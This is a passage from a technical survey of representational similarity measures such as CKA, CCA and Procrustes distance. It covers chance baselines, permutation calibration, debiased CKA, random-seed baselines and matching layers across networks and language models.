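Suppose the layer has $M$ neurons and there are $M$ classes whose difference vectors $g(y)-g(y_0)$ are linearly independent. Put these vectors into the columns of a matrix $L$, and do the same for a second network with layer $f'$ and matrix $L'$. If both networks give exactly the same probabilities, then $L^\top f(s)=L'^\top f'(s)$, and therefore

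$$f(s)=(L^\top)^{-1}L'^\top f'(s).$$

If both networks also use all $M$ dimensions, an invertible linear map relates the two layers. Networks with equal probabilities then have a mean CCA of 1, but their CKA can vary, as with the plain and stretched networks.

Nearly equal probabilities do not guarantee similar representations. Two classifiers might both be almost certain about every image, but one places the cluster of cat images next to the dogs and the other places it next to the trucks. This difference affects only which wrong class comes second. If that class has a probability of one in a million, the difference adds little to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the divergence can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map comes close to relating the two layers. They also found that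 some networks trained on the CIFAR-10 image dataset performed about equally well but had very dissimilar representations, apparently for this reason.

This matters for choosing a ground truth because the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the previous section also weights each class by its probability. The divergence between two networks can therefore be near zero even when they arrange the classes differently. Nielsen and colleagues define another distance, based on the logarithms of the probabilities. If that distance is small, the networks' last layers are guaranteed to be similar up to an invertible linear map.

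### What a decoder could read from a layer

Geometry has a firmer connection to function if "function" means the information that a readout could extract from the layer. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, showed that CKA and CCA both measure agreement between linear decoders. A linear decoder predicts a target $z$, one number per input, by a weighted sum $Xw$ of the neurons. Harvey and colleagues choose the weights to maximize

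$$\frac1n z^\top Xw-\frac12 w^\top Gw ,$$

where the first term rewards predictions that match the target and the matrix $G$ sets a penalty. If $G$ is the identity, the penalty falls on large weights. The best weights are then $X^\top z/n$, so the predictions are $XX^\top z/n$. The other network's predictions for the same target are $YY^\top z/n$.

To measure agreement, multiply the two lists of predictions entry by entry, add up, and average over random targets whose entries are uncorrelated and have variance 1:

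$$\mathbb E\left[\frac{1}{n^2}\,z^\top XX^\top YY^\top z\right]=\frac{1}{n^2}\,\langle XX^\top,YY^\top\rangle_F .$$

Dividing the agreement between two networks by the square root of the product of each network's agreement with itself gives linear CKA exactly. If $G$ is instead the covariance matrix $X^\top X/n$, the penalty applies to large predictions, and the same calculation gives the average squared canonical correlation for layers of equal width.

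The penalty explains the scores of the plain and stretched networks. A CCA-type decoder can use a weight as large as it needs, so it fully recovers the squeezed direction and the decoders of the two networks agree. A CKA-type decoder is penalized for large weights. In the stretched network, its predictions for a target that follows the first input coordinate are 10,000 times larger than for one that follows the second, whereas in the plain network the two are equal. CKA is lower because some information is harder to read, although none is missing.

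The average runs over random labellings of the inputs, most of which no one would want to decode. In such a labelling, two nearly identical photographs are no more likely to get similar labels than two very different ones. The average can therefore be high even when there is complete disagreement on a particular task. To check for this, Harvey and colleagues suggest computing the agreement for chosen labellings, and they give formulas for the best and worst possible labelling.

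They also relate decoders to the Procrustes distance. Scale both representations to unit norm, let $d$ be the Procrustes distance between them, and let $E$ be the average squared difference between the predictions of the two CKA-type decoders. Then

$$\frac{d^4}{R}\;\le\;E\;\le\;\frac{4d^2-d^4}{R},$$

where $R$ is the effective number of dimensions in which $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$ differ, and is at least 2. A small Procrustes distance forces $E$ to be small. The converse depends on $R$. If $E=0.01$ and $R=2$, then $d^2$ is at most 0.14, but if $R=100$ it can be as high as 1, on a scale from 0 to 2. When many dimensions differ slightly, Procrustes can therefore report a large distance between layers whose decoders nearly agree on average.

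*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* replaces these decoders with any specified family of readouts. A representation's usable information about a label is how much the best readout in the family reduces the prediction loss. Two representations are functionally similar for a label if neither adds usable information about the label to the other, and representationally similar if neither adds usable information about the whole input to the other.

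Under this definition, and with some conditions on the family, representational similarity implies functional similarity for every label that depends only on the input, because such a label requires no information beyond the input. Functional similarity doesn't imply representational similarity, because two networks can discard different details and still keep everything the label requires. If the label depends only on shape, for example, one network may discard colour and the other position.

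The experiments behind the accuracy-ratio result in the previous section covered 58 image classifiers and 12,459 pairs of layers. The representational score was the share of one layer's variance that the best allowed map could predict from the other layer, using the lower value of the two directions. For every pair, general linear maps scored higher than rotations with uniform scaling, which scored higher than rotations alone. The plain and stretched networks are an extreme case, with a score of 1 under general linear maps and 0.51 under rotation and scaling. In fully connected networks, CKA and RSA followed the rotation-and-scaling score closely ($R^2$ of 0.94 and 0.91), and SVCCA followed it less closely (0.65).

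The proof requires that the maps between the two layers lose no information, but real scores fall short of 1. A map that predicts 99% of a layer's variance may miss a low-variance direction that a task needs. The experiments also compared only networks of the same broad type and included no transformers.

### Decodable information and used information

The usable-information results and those of Braun and colleagues are both right, because they rest on different definitions of function. In the usable-information theory, function is what some readout in a stated class could extract from a layer, so the same representation implies functional similarity. This definition does not require the networks' own final layers to agree. For Braun and colleagues, function is what the network outputs, which also depends on the readout it actually has, so the same representation can support different functions.

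Suppose we add two nuisance ReLU neurons to the plain network. One responds to $e_1$ and the other to $-e_1$, each with an activation of 100. Both have outgoing weights of zero, so the network's outputs don't change. A linear probe on this "padded" network can tell perfectly whether an input lies on the first axis or the second, but no linear probe on the plain network gets more than three of the four inputs right.

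| Compared with the plain network | Same outputs? | Same linearly decodable information? | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stretched | yes | yes | 0.71 |
| Swapped | no | yes | 1 |
| Padded | yes | no | 0.63 |

A probe can decode information that a network does not use, meaning information that does not affect the network's output. The padded network, for example, holds decodable information about the axis, but removing both extra neurons would change no output. A network can also use information that a linear probe misses, because its nonlinear later layers can combine activations in ways that a weighted sum cannot.

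CKA fails to track the swapped network's outputs, but a similarity measure with this limitation may still be a good indicator of what information the layer contains.

### Why the mechanism stays open

Two networks can have the same outputs and the same hidden activations for every input and still work differently. Suppose each network has a hidden layer of two neurons that both copy the input number $s$, so the activations are $(s,s)$. One network reads its output from the left neuron, with readout weights $(1,0)$, and the other from the right, with weights $(0,1)$. Both output $s$, and every similarity measure gives them a perfect score. If we set the left neuron to zero in both networks, the first outputs zero for every input, while the second still outputs $s$.

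A layer's activations also don't determine how the earlier layers computed them. For example, a layer that holds a sorted list has the same activations whichever sorting procedure the earlier layers ran. Sun and Toneva studied networks with known algorithms that gave nearly the same answers by six different methods. They cite a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits.

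The inputs add a further difficulty because their features often occur together. If every boat in the test images is on water, a network that detects boats and one that detects water may group those images the same way. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues note in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* that RSA has produced contradictory findings, particularly in comparisons of primate vision with deep networks.

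Networks with different geometry can also share a mechanism. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Maheswaranathan and colleagues in which recurrent networks, which process inputs step by step, performed a task with similar algorithms but different representational geometry. The plain and stretched networks are a simpler case. They carry out the same two steps, but their hidden activations are scaled differently.

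## Finding the score that chance alone produces

Two layers with unrelated representations can have a linear CKA of 0.9. The score depends partly on how many neurons the layers have and how many inputs were used, so a raw 0.9 can be strong evidence of similarity or no evidence at all. To tell which, one needs the null distribution, which is the distribution of scores that a measure gives when the two representations are unrelated.

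### How width raises the score

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, trace the problem to the covariances between neurons. Suppose two layers have $d_x$ and $d_y$ neurons, and all activations are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The true covariance between any neuron in one layer and any neuron in the other is zero. In a sample of $n$ inputs it comes out slightly above or below zero, with a variance of $1/(n-1)$. Linear CKA squares these covariances before adding them up, so the errors cannot cancel. If $C=X^\top Y/(n-1)$ is the matrix of sample covariances, then

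$$\mathbb E\,\|C\|_F^2=\frac{d_xd_y}{n-1}.$$

With 1,024 neurons in each layer and 1,024 inputs, about a million small squared errors add up to 1,025.

CKA divides this total by the Frobenius norms of the two layers' own covariance matrices. For layers of equal width $d$, each norm is about $\sqrt{d+d^2/n}$, so the chance score is roughly

$$\frac{d^2/n}{d+d^2/n}=\frac{d}{d+n}.$$

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap has a different baseline. Each input has $n-1$ possible neighbours. If the layers are unrelated, an input's neighbour in one layer has a probability of $k/(n-1)$ of also being among its $k$ neighbours in the other, whatever the width. With 1,024 inputs, the baselines are:

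| Neurons per layer | Chance linear CKA | Chance overlap of 10 nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

Chance alone can also produce high linear CKA between layers of unequal width. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared a random matrix of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 neurons with other random matrices of 10 to 250,000 neurons. Linear CKA rose steadily with the width of the second matrix, from about 0.07 to about 0.71 according to an approximation they cite.

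Gröger and colleagues also tested other measures on random data. A similarity score based on Procrustes distance rises with $d/n$, as CKA does. PWCCA approaches its maximum once there are about as many neurons as inputs, while mean CCA peaks at that point and then falls. RSA stays near zero, and SVCCA hardly changes, because it first reduces each layer to a few components.

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and this lowers the baseline of CKA. The participation ratio measures the effective number of dimensions from the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the principal components:

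$$\gamma=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

A layer with one eigenvalue of 100 and nine of 1 has ten dimensions, but its $\gamma$ is only about 1.2. For Gaussian data with the same $\gamma$ in both layers, the chance score is about $\gamma/(\gamma+n)$. Two pairs of networks can therefore have different chance scores even if all the layers are equally wide.

This probably explains why adding random noise to a representation raised its ordinary CKA score in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026). Noise spreads the variance over more directions, which increases $\gamma$.

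Width also inflates the score of networks that do share a signal. Suppose each layer mixes a common signal with its own noise, in proportions that would give a CKA of 0.25 with unlimited inputs. With $n$ inputs and a baseline of $b=d/(d+n)$, the score is about $b+(1-b)\times 0.25$. This is 0.625 when $d=n$ and 0.917 when $d=8n$, although the proportion of shared signal is the same in both cases. Gröger and colleagues prove that in such a mixture, with $n$ fixed, the score approaches 1 as the width grows, however weak the shared signal.

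### Reporting the best of many layers

Researchers often don't know in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 such pairs. If each pair had a 5% chance of exceeding some threshold and the pairs were independent, the chance that at least one exceeded it would be 99.9%.

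Layers of the same network are not independent, but Gröger and colleagues derive a limit that holds anyway. If $M$ is the number of pairs and the null scores have mean $\mu$ and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\mathbb E[\text{highest score}]\le\mu+3\sigma\sqrt{\log M}.$$

The limit grows with the number of layers, so deeper networks can appear more similar simply because there are more pairs to choose from.

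For linear CKA on a large sample, searching for the highest-scoring pair of layers can have a tiny effect compared with width. With independent Gaussian data, the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the chance score is about $\sqrt2/(d+n)$, or 0.0007 for 1,024 neurons and 1,024 inputs. Two 128-layer networks have 16,384 pairs, and if their scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest would exceed the average by only about 0.003. That is enough to make an ordinary significance test badly wrong, but it hardly changes the score. The search matters more when the layers have different baselines, because the highest score then tends to come from the pair with the highest baseline, such as the two widest layers.

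### Calibration by permutation

Gröger and colleagues correct for both width and depth with one procedure, which works for any similarity measure:

1. Compute the statistic $s$ that you intend to report. This may be the score of a single pair of layers or the highest score over all pairs.
2. Randomly reorder the inputs in one network's representations, so that responses to different inputs are paired with each other. Use the same order for every layer of that network.
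3. Recompute the reported statistic from the beginning, including any search for the highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new random orders until you have $K$ null values.
5. Sort the null values together with $s$ from lowest to highest. The value at position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(K+1)\rceil$ is the critical value $\tau$, where $\alpha$ is the false-positive rate you are willing to accept.
6. Rescale the statistic, where $s_{\max}$ is the highest possible score, usually 1:

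$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{s_{\max}-\tau},\,0\right).$$

With $K=200$ permutations and $\alpha=0.05$, the critical value is the 191st lowest of 201 scores (the 200 null scores and the observed score $s$), so $s$ must be among the ten highest to count as above chance. The p-value is one plus the number of null scores at least as high as $s$, all divided by $K+1$. Its minimum here is 1/201, or about 0.005.

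Reordering the inputs leaves each layer's geometry intact, so width, effective dimension and any unusual distribution of the activations affect the null scores just as they affect the real one. The experimenter therefore doesn't need a formula for the baseline.

Using the same order for all of a network's layers preserves their resemblance to one another. With a separate order for each layer, the null scores would be less correlated, their maximum would tend to be higher, and the test would be too strict. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest result doesn't work either. When Gröger and colleagues tried this, the result still rose with the number of layers.

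The mixture of signal and noise shows why the last step rescales the score. Its critical value $\tau$ is close to the baseline, at about 0.500 for $d=n$ and 0.889 for $d=8n$. Rescaling changes the raw scores of 0.625 and 0.917 both to about 0.25, the value that an unlimited number of inputs would give.

Gröger and colleagues tested the procedure on artificial data with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 neurons, using 200 permutations and $\alpha=0.05$. When the two representations were independent, the false positive rate stayed at or below 5%, and calibrated scores stayed at zero even for distributions with many extreme values. When the representations shared a signal, the detection rate rose quickly with the signal's strength. They also compared two unrelated artificial networks with eight times as many neurons as inputs, increasing their depth from 2 to 128 layers. The highest raw CKA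 rose with depth, but the calibrated value remained stable.

They also checked that the correction responds to width in real networks. Using 1,024 images, they compared vision transformers from the same family that differed in width but shared their training data and objective. The critical value increased with the combined width of the two layers (correlation 0.88). They developed the method mainly to re-examine the evidence that vision and language models converge as they grow.

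In their tests, the critical value stabilized after about 50 permutations, but calibrated scores needed 100 to 200, and the team recommends at least 200. For linear CKA, this took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on an older graphics card. The test computes the table of inner products once and then reorders it for each permutation. CCA and Procrustes distance take longer because each permutation requires a new matrix decomposition.

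### When the inputs come in clusters

Shuffling inputs, like shuffling networks in a Mantel test, is valid only if the items shuffled are interchangeable. Inputs that form groups, such as frames from the same video or sentences from the same document, are not interchangeable.

Suppose the inputs are 1,000 frames from 20 video clips, and the 50 frames of each clip are nearly identical. The sample then contains only about 20 different inputs, so chance CKA for two unrelated layers with 20 independent neurons each is about $20/(20+20)=0.5$. Shuffling the frames individually breaks up the clips and gives null scores around 0.01. Compared with these, a score of 0.5 would make the unrelated layers appear strongly similar.

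Neighbourhood measures have the same problem. Both networks normally place the frames of a clip close together, so in each network an input's ten nearest neighbours all come from the other 49 frames of its clip. Chance overlap is then 10/49, or about 0.20, while free shuffling again gives 0.01.

Gröger and colleagues recommend using only permutations that preserve the groups. Moving whole clips, with their frames kept together, tests whether the networks represent the relationships between clips similarly. Shuffling frames only within their own clip tests whether the networks share any structure finer than which clip a frame belongs to. The first test needs enough clips, since five clips have only 120 possible orders.

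### Debiased CKA

CKA can also be corrected directly. The diagonal entries of $XX^\top$ are the squared lengths of the layer's responses to each input. They are positive in every network, so the diagonals of two tables match even when the networks are unrelated. The other entries can be positive or negative, and for unrelated networks their products average about zero. The baseline therefore comes almost entirely from the diagonal.

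Debiased CKA removes the diagonal and adjusts the centring to compensate. Starting from the uncentred table of inner products with its diagonal set to zero, call the table $K$ and replace each off-diagonal entry by

$$\tilde K_{ij}=K_{ij}-\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{l}K_{il}-\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{l}K_{lj}+\frac{1}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{l,m}K_{lm},$$

and leave the diagonal at zero. The score is the cosine between the two tables corrected in this way. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is close to 0 for unrelated representations. Kornblith and colleagues had already described this version in an update of their 2019 paper, but Murphy and colleagues found that researchers were still publishing results with the uncorrected one.

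They compared activity in the visual brain areas of people looking at photographs with activity in the layers of two image classifiers, first with the brain responses matched to the correct photographs and then with the responses shuffled. For functional MRI, ordinary CKA was only slightly higher for matched responses than for shuffled ones, and for magnetoencephalography, which records magnetic fields outside the head, the two were equal. Most of the apparent similarity was therefore the baseline that chance alone produces. Debiased CKA was zero for shuffled responses and slightly positive for matched MRI responses. It also reproduced the earlier finding that early visual areas resemble early layers and later areas resemble later layers, which ordinary CKA had hidden.

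In Gröger and colleagues' artificial data, calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA, so debiased CKA is a quick alternative for a single pair of layers. It does not provide a p-value or correct for choosing the best of many layers, and other measures need their own corrections.

Debiased CKA can also be too low if the recorded neurons are only a sample of a larger population. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that it then comes to about the true value multiplied by

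$$\sqrt{\frac{Q_a}{Q_a+\gamma_a-1}\cdot\frac{Q_b}{Q_b+\gamma_b-1}}\,,$$

where $Q_a$ and $Q_b$ are the numbers of recorded neurons and $\gamma_a$ and $\gamma_b$ are the effective dimensions of the full populations. If two populations are perfectly aligned and each has 300 effective dimensions, recording 200 neurons from each gives a debiased CKA of about 0.40 instead of 1.

Chun and colleagues corrected this by also excluding products of a neuron with itself. They tested their estimator on two separate sets of electrodes in the same visual area of a monkey, where the true similarity should be 1. Debiased CKA was far too low, while the new estimator came close to 1 even with few electrodes.

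Gröger and colleagues object that this estimator stayed near its maximum of 1 whenever their artificial data contained a shared signal, far above both debiased and calibrated CKA. They attribute this to their data not meeting the estimator's assumption about dependence between neurons. However, a value near 1 makes sense if the neurons are a sample from an unlimited population, because noise that is independent in each neuron averages out and leaves only the shared signal. An experimenter who records every neuron in two layers and wants to compare those layers can use debiased CKA. Chun and colleagues' estimator is better suited to brain recordings, or to random subsets of a layer's neurons used to study the whole layer.

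### Similarity inherited from the inputs

A score above the permutation baseline shows only that the two representations are related, possibly just because both networks received the same images.

For example, suppose two untrained layers each compute many random weighted sums of an image's pixels. If the layers are wide, each approximately preserves the inner products between images, up to a constant factor. The two layers' inner products therefore nearly match, up to scale, and their CKA approaches 1. Shuffling the images for one network destroys this match, so the real score is far above the null scores unless the images have so many effective dimensions that the null scores are already near 1. The pair passes the permutation test even though neither network has learned anything.

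Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, found a similar effect in ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. They made two random networks by adding strong noise to every weight of a trained one. On 20 images, the first layers of these networks had a CKA of 0.99. A trained network and a version fine-tuned on similar images scored only 0.95.

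To correct for this, Cui and colleagues compute a table $K_0$ of inner products between the raw inputs and subtract as much of it as possible from each network's table $K$:

$$K'=K-\hat\alpha K_0,\qquad \hat\alpha=\frac{\langle K_0,K\rangle_F}{\langle K_0,K_0\rangle_F}.$$

They then remove any negative eigenvalues from $K'$, because CKA requires tables without them, and compute CKA as usual. After the correction, the random networks scored 0.43 and the trained and fine-tuned pair scored 0.72, reversing their original order.

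They tested the correction more thoroughly with a null distribution made from 50 random networks. They compared 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and expected the early layers to be similar. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, all 50 pairs scored above the null distribution with corrected CKA. With ordinary CKA, none did when the random networks were made by adding noise, and 28% did when they were made by shuffling a trained network's weights. In the last two blocks, no pair scored above the null distribution with either version.

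The correction also helped in a test of fine-tuning on different languages. Cui and colleagues expected a language model to change less when it was fine-tuned on a language closer to English. The rank correlation between a language's closeness to English and the fine-tuned model's similarity to the original was −0.36 for ordinary CKA and 0.92 for the corrected version. The correction made a negligible difference to the correlation with differences in accuracy on corrupted images, which rose from 0.139 to 0.145.

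The subtraction assumes that the inputs contribute additively to $K$. This is more plausible for early layers than for late ones, which have transformed the inputs many times. The subtraction may also remove similarity that matters. If two trained networks both preserve the resemblance between images because their task depends on it, the corrected score will understate what they have in common. The original score of 0.99 correctly described the geometry of the two random networks, but it would be wrong to attribute that similarity to training.

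Some pairs of random networks fail the permutation test. Gröger and colleagues gave unrelated random networks the same Gaussian inputs and found a calibrated CKA of zero. These inputs vary equally in all directions, so they have no dominant pattern for both networks to preserve. Photographs, however, differ strongly in features such as overall brightness, which almost any first layer preserves. Shared inputs alone can therefore produce a high score for some datasets and architectures. The experimenter can check for this by comparing untrained networks of the same architectures on the same inputs, and use their scores as a second baseline.

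## Comparing random seeds and matching layers

An untrained network shows what an architecture does to its inputs before it learns anything. Researchers also compare trained networks that differ only in their random seed, both to check whether a measure can match corresponding layers and to judge how large a distance must be to exceed what a change of seed alone would produce.

### Finding the corresponding layer

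To test their criterion that corresponding layers should match best, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. For each layer of each network, they searched each of the other networks for the most similar layer and checked whether it was the one in the same position. For $N$ networks with $L$ layers and a similarity measure $s$,

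$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{N(N-1)L}\sum_{a\neq b}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\mathbf 1\!\left[\arg\max_{m}\,s\big(X^{a}_{\ell},X^{b}_{m}\big)=\ell\right],$$

where $X^a_\ell$ is the representation in layer $\ell$ of network $a$. Without the output layer, each network has nine layers, so guessing would be right about 11% of the time.

They repeated the test on ten Transformer encoders trained to translate English into German. Each encoder has 12 sublayers that alternate between attention, which combines information from different words, and a feed-forward step, which processes each word separately. Each sublayer adds its output to its input, and the results depended on whether they recorded the activations before or after this addition.

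| Measure | Convolutional network | Transformer, before addition | Transformer, after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1.4% | 94.9% | 90.9% |
| SVCCA | 9.9% | 89.5% | 75.9% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 96.1% | 87.0% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 76.0% | 36.9% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 86.0% | 73.6% |
| Guessing | 11% | 8% | 8% |

The best-known finding is linear CKA's near-perfect result on the convolutional network, but it did not carry over to the Transformers. All the measures did much better than guessing on the Transformers, and PWCCA beat linear CKA at three of the four points in a sublayer where activations were recorded.

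Layer width may explain much of the difference. The Transformer's layers are all equally wide, while the convolutional network's vary greatly. For two unrelated layers, the mean squared canonical correlation is about $m/n$, where $m$ is the width of the wider layer and $n$ is the number of examples. If every position in every channel counts as a neuron, the first convolutional layer has 16,384 neurons and some later ones have 4,096. With the 50,000 training images, $m/n$ is about 0.33 for the first layer and 0.08 for those later ones. Wide layers would therefore tend to score higher even when unrelated, which could explain why mean CCA did worse than guessing.

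The test uses only the order of the scores. A measure that gave the correct layer 0.991 and every other layer 0.990 would have perfect accuracy. High accuracy therefore shows that a measure can tell layers apart across seeds, but it does not show how similar the differently seeded networks are.

### The seed test on BERT

Ding and colleagues compared the effect of changing the seed with the effect of changing the layer. They took five pairs of BERT base models, pretrained from different seeds, and measured the distance from each layer of one model to every layer of both. They expected corresponding layers of the two models to be much closer than far-apart layers of the same model.

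PWCCA failed this test because the two layer-7 representations were further apart than layer 7 was from any other layer of its own network. Under CKA, the two layer 7s were closer to each other than layer 7 was to layer 4 or layer 10 of its own network. Procrustes distance was less specific than CKA and could make this distinction only for layers four to five positions apart.

PWCCA can fail this test and still identify corresponding Transformer layers, because the two tests involve different comparisons. Of the second model's layers, layer 7 may be the closest to the first model's layer 7, even if every other layer of the first model is closer still.

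Ding and colleagues suggest that changing the random seed adds noise mainly to unimportant principal components, but layers of the same network tend to preserve these components. CCA-based measures may give them too much weight.

### Building a seed baseline

Ding and colleagues also used the average distance between seeds as a threshold, and called a difference detectable only if it exceeded this distance. An average does not show how much the seeds vary, so it is better to collect the full distributions:

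1. Train at least five networks of the same architecture, and preferably ten, changing only the seed.
2. For each layer, compute the score between every pair of networks. This is the between-seed distribution.
3. Compare each layer with the other layers of its own network, and sort the scores by how many layers apart they are. This within-seed distribution shows how much a change of depth matters.
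4. Create several untrained networks of the same architecture. Compare them with the trained networks and with each other.
5. Score the pair of interest on the same inputs, with the same preparation and correction for chance, and report its score alongside these distributions.

The number of seeds limits what the baseline can show. Suppose we want to test whether a network trained on different data is unusual compared with ten baseline networks. We compute each of the 11 networks' mean similarity to the other ten. If the data made no difference, the new network would be equally likely to have any rank, so even the lowest rank gives a p-value of 1/11, or about 0.09. We need at least 19 baseline networks to reach 0.05. If we can train several networks on the new data, five per condition are enough for the label-shuffling test described earlier.

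Training ten large language models with different random seeds is expensive, but some sets of such models already exist. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 pretraining runs to the Pythia family of language models, giving ten seeds at each of five model sizes.

Two training conditions can also share seeds, so that each network in one condition has a partner in the other. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) uses this pairing to compare networks with different training histories. It resamples the seeds 10,000 times, keeping partners together, to estimate the uncertainty of the mean. It also reports how often the networks' predictions disagree, which shows whether a difference in CKA comes with a difference in behaviour.

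Comparing trained networks with untrained ones shows where the low end of a similarity scale lies. In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026), debiased CKA was 0.01 to 0.06 between trained image classifiers and untrained networks of the same architecture. It was 0.36 to 0.54 between different architectures, and 0.90 to 0.94 between a network and a copy with altered weights but the same function. The low end depends on the measure. For GoogLeNet, trained and untrained networks had a debiased CKA of 0.05 but a Bures similarity (a relative of Procrustes distance) of 0.38.

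A separate control compares untrained networks with each other. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) found that untrained vision networks shared features with each other far above chance. Architecture alone may therefore produce some of the similarity between two trained networks, even when a trained network looks very different from an untrained one.

One untrained network is not enough as a control, because its score depends partly on its random seed. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026), which compares vision models with brain recordings, averages its untrained controls over four seeds. Scores varied more between seeds for the ResNet and VGG architectures than for a vision transformer, but the untrained averages were still below the trained models' scores.

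A simple way to place a score $s$ on this scale is

$$r=\frac{s-\bar s_{\text{untrained}}}{\bar s_{\text{seed}}-\bar s_{\text{untrained}}},$$

where $\bar s_{\text{seed}}$ is the mean score between trained networks with different seeds and $\bar s_{\text{untrained}}$ is the mean between untrained ones. If these are 0.80 and 0.20, a score of 0.65 gives $r=0.75$. The pair has three quarters of the similarity that training adds between seeds. A value near 1 means that the two networks are about as similar as two seeds, which is weaker than saying that they are the same.

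The ratio can mislead if the seed baseline changes. Suppose a new training method lowers the score from 0.65 to 0.55 and the seed baseline from 0.80 to 0.60. Then $r$ rises to 0.875 even though the networks have become less similar. *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (2026) reports a real case in models of brain activity from different people. Training the models for similarity across people shrank the gap between their agreement and its estimated ceiling by 0.057. But agreement, measured by RSA, fell from 0.153 to 0.135, and the gap shrank only because the ceiling fell further. Papers should report the raw score and both baselines along with $r$.

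### When a seed makes a real difference

A measure that gave every pair of networks the same score would be unaffected by the seed, but it would also be useless. Ding and colleagues revised their assumption that seeds should not matter, partly because the fine-tuning seed could change how a model handles unfamiliar sentences.

The seed can matter more than the variable under study. In *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning*, the seed accounted for 57 to 69% of the variance in the representational measures, so the analysis emphasizes averages over seeds. *PolyPythias* found that language-model training was largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. If one run in ten went badly, a good measure should place it far from the other nine.

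An experimenter should therefore measure the behaviour of the baseline networks as well as their similarity. If the pairs with the lowest similarity also disagree most in their predictions, the measure's response to the seed is probably informative. If all the pairs are equally close in behaviour, the response is still only weak evidence of a fault in the measure.

### How skip connections affect layer matching

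Layer matching also assumes that each layer is distinctive and that layers become less alike with distance. Skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, can break both assumptions. In the language models that Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) studied in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, a layer computes

$$h_{l+1}=h_l+a_l+m_l ,$$

where $h_l$ is the sum passed on by the earlier layers, and $a_l$ and $m_l$ are the outputs of the layer's attention and feed-forward sublayers. Each layer thus starts with everything its predecessors added. In Llama 3.1 70B, most layers in the second half changed this sum much less than layers in the first half did.

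Neighbouring layers can look alike mostly because skip connections add each layer's input to its output. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites a finding that the outputs of adjacent transformer layers have a Procrustes similarity of about 0.99 and that removing the skip connections weakens the linear relationship between them.

*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) used linear CKA to estimate how many distinct layers 16 language models appear to have. For models with at least 7 billion parameters and 32 to 64 layers, the estimates were only 1.15 to 2.30. Control experiments showed that accumulation through skip connections is enough to produce such values, so the low estimates are not direct evidence that the models waste their layers. With layer states constructed to be orthogonal, the estimate was almost equal to the actual number of layers.

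This complicates the seed test on BERT, which also has skip connections. Much of layer 7's activations are carried over from layer 6, but none come from the other model. This overlap may partly explain why PWCCA places layers of the same model close together.

In a residual network, a layer's output can resemble the output two positions away more than the activations right next to it. Kornblith and colleagues found that, in a 62-layer residual network, activations recorded after the residual additions resembled each other, while those inside the blocks did not. *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?* (2021) replicated this pattern and found that activations inside a block were largely similar only to themselves. Experimenters can avoid this problem by comparing only activations from the same point in each block.

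Some layers have no unique match, and picking the wrong layer is hardly an error when the candidates hold nearly the same information. *Model Stitching* found that each layer in one small residual network was extremely similar to every layer at an earlier relative depth in another, rather than to a single counterpart as expected. Kornblith and colleagues saw a similar problem in a convolutional network without skip connections when they made it eight times deeper. More than half its layers closely resembled the last one under CKA, and probe accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

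### Matching layers across language models

Two language models with 32 and 42 layers have no layers that correspond by design. Researchers instead check whether the best-matching layers fall at the same relative depth, such as 30% of the way through each model.

In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) compared the layers of 24 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model 2,048 web texts and recorded the activations for the last token (a word or piece of a word) in each text. They then compared every layer of one model with every layer of another by counting how many of each text's ten nearest neighbours the two layers shared. The most similar layers were usually at similar relative depths. For one text, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of the ten neighbours, and layer 30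 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma shared six. Layers 10 and 30 of Llama had no neighbours in common for that text.

Wolfram and Schein arranged the scores for each pair of models in a table and compared the average near the diagonal, where relative depths match, with the average elsewhere. Cells in the same row share a layer, and skip connections link neighbouring rows, which violates an ordinary t-test's assumption that the cells are independent. They therefore cut the table into overlapping 5-by-5 blocks and reassembled random blocks into new tables, which preserved local similarity but destroyed the overall pattern. After 100,000 repetitions for each pair of models, the highest p-value was 0.005. The t-test had given p-values no higher than 0.0000008.

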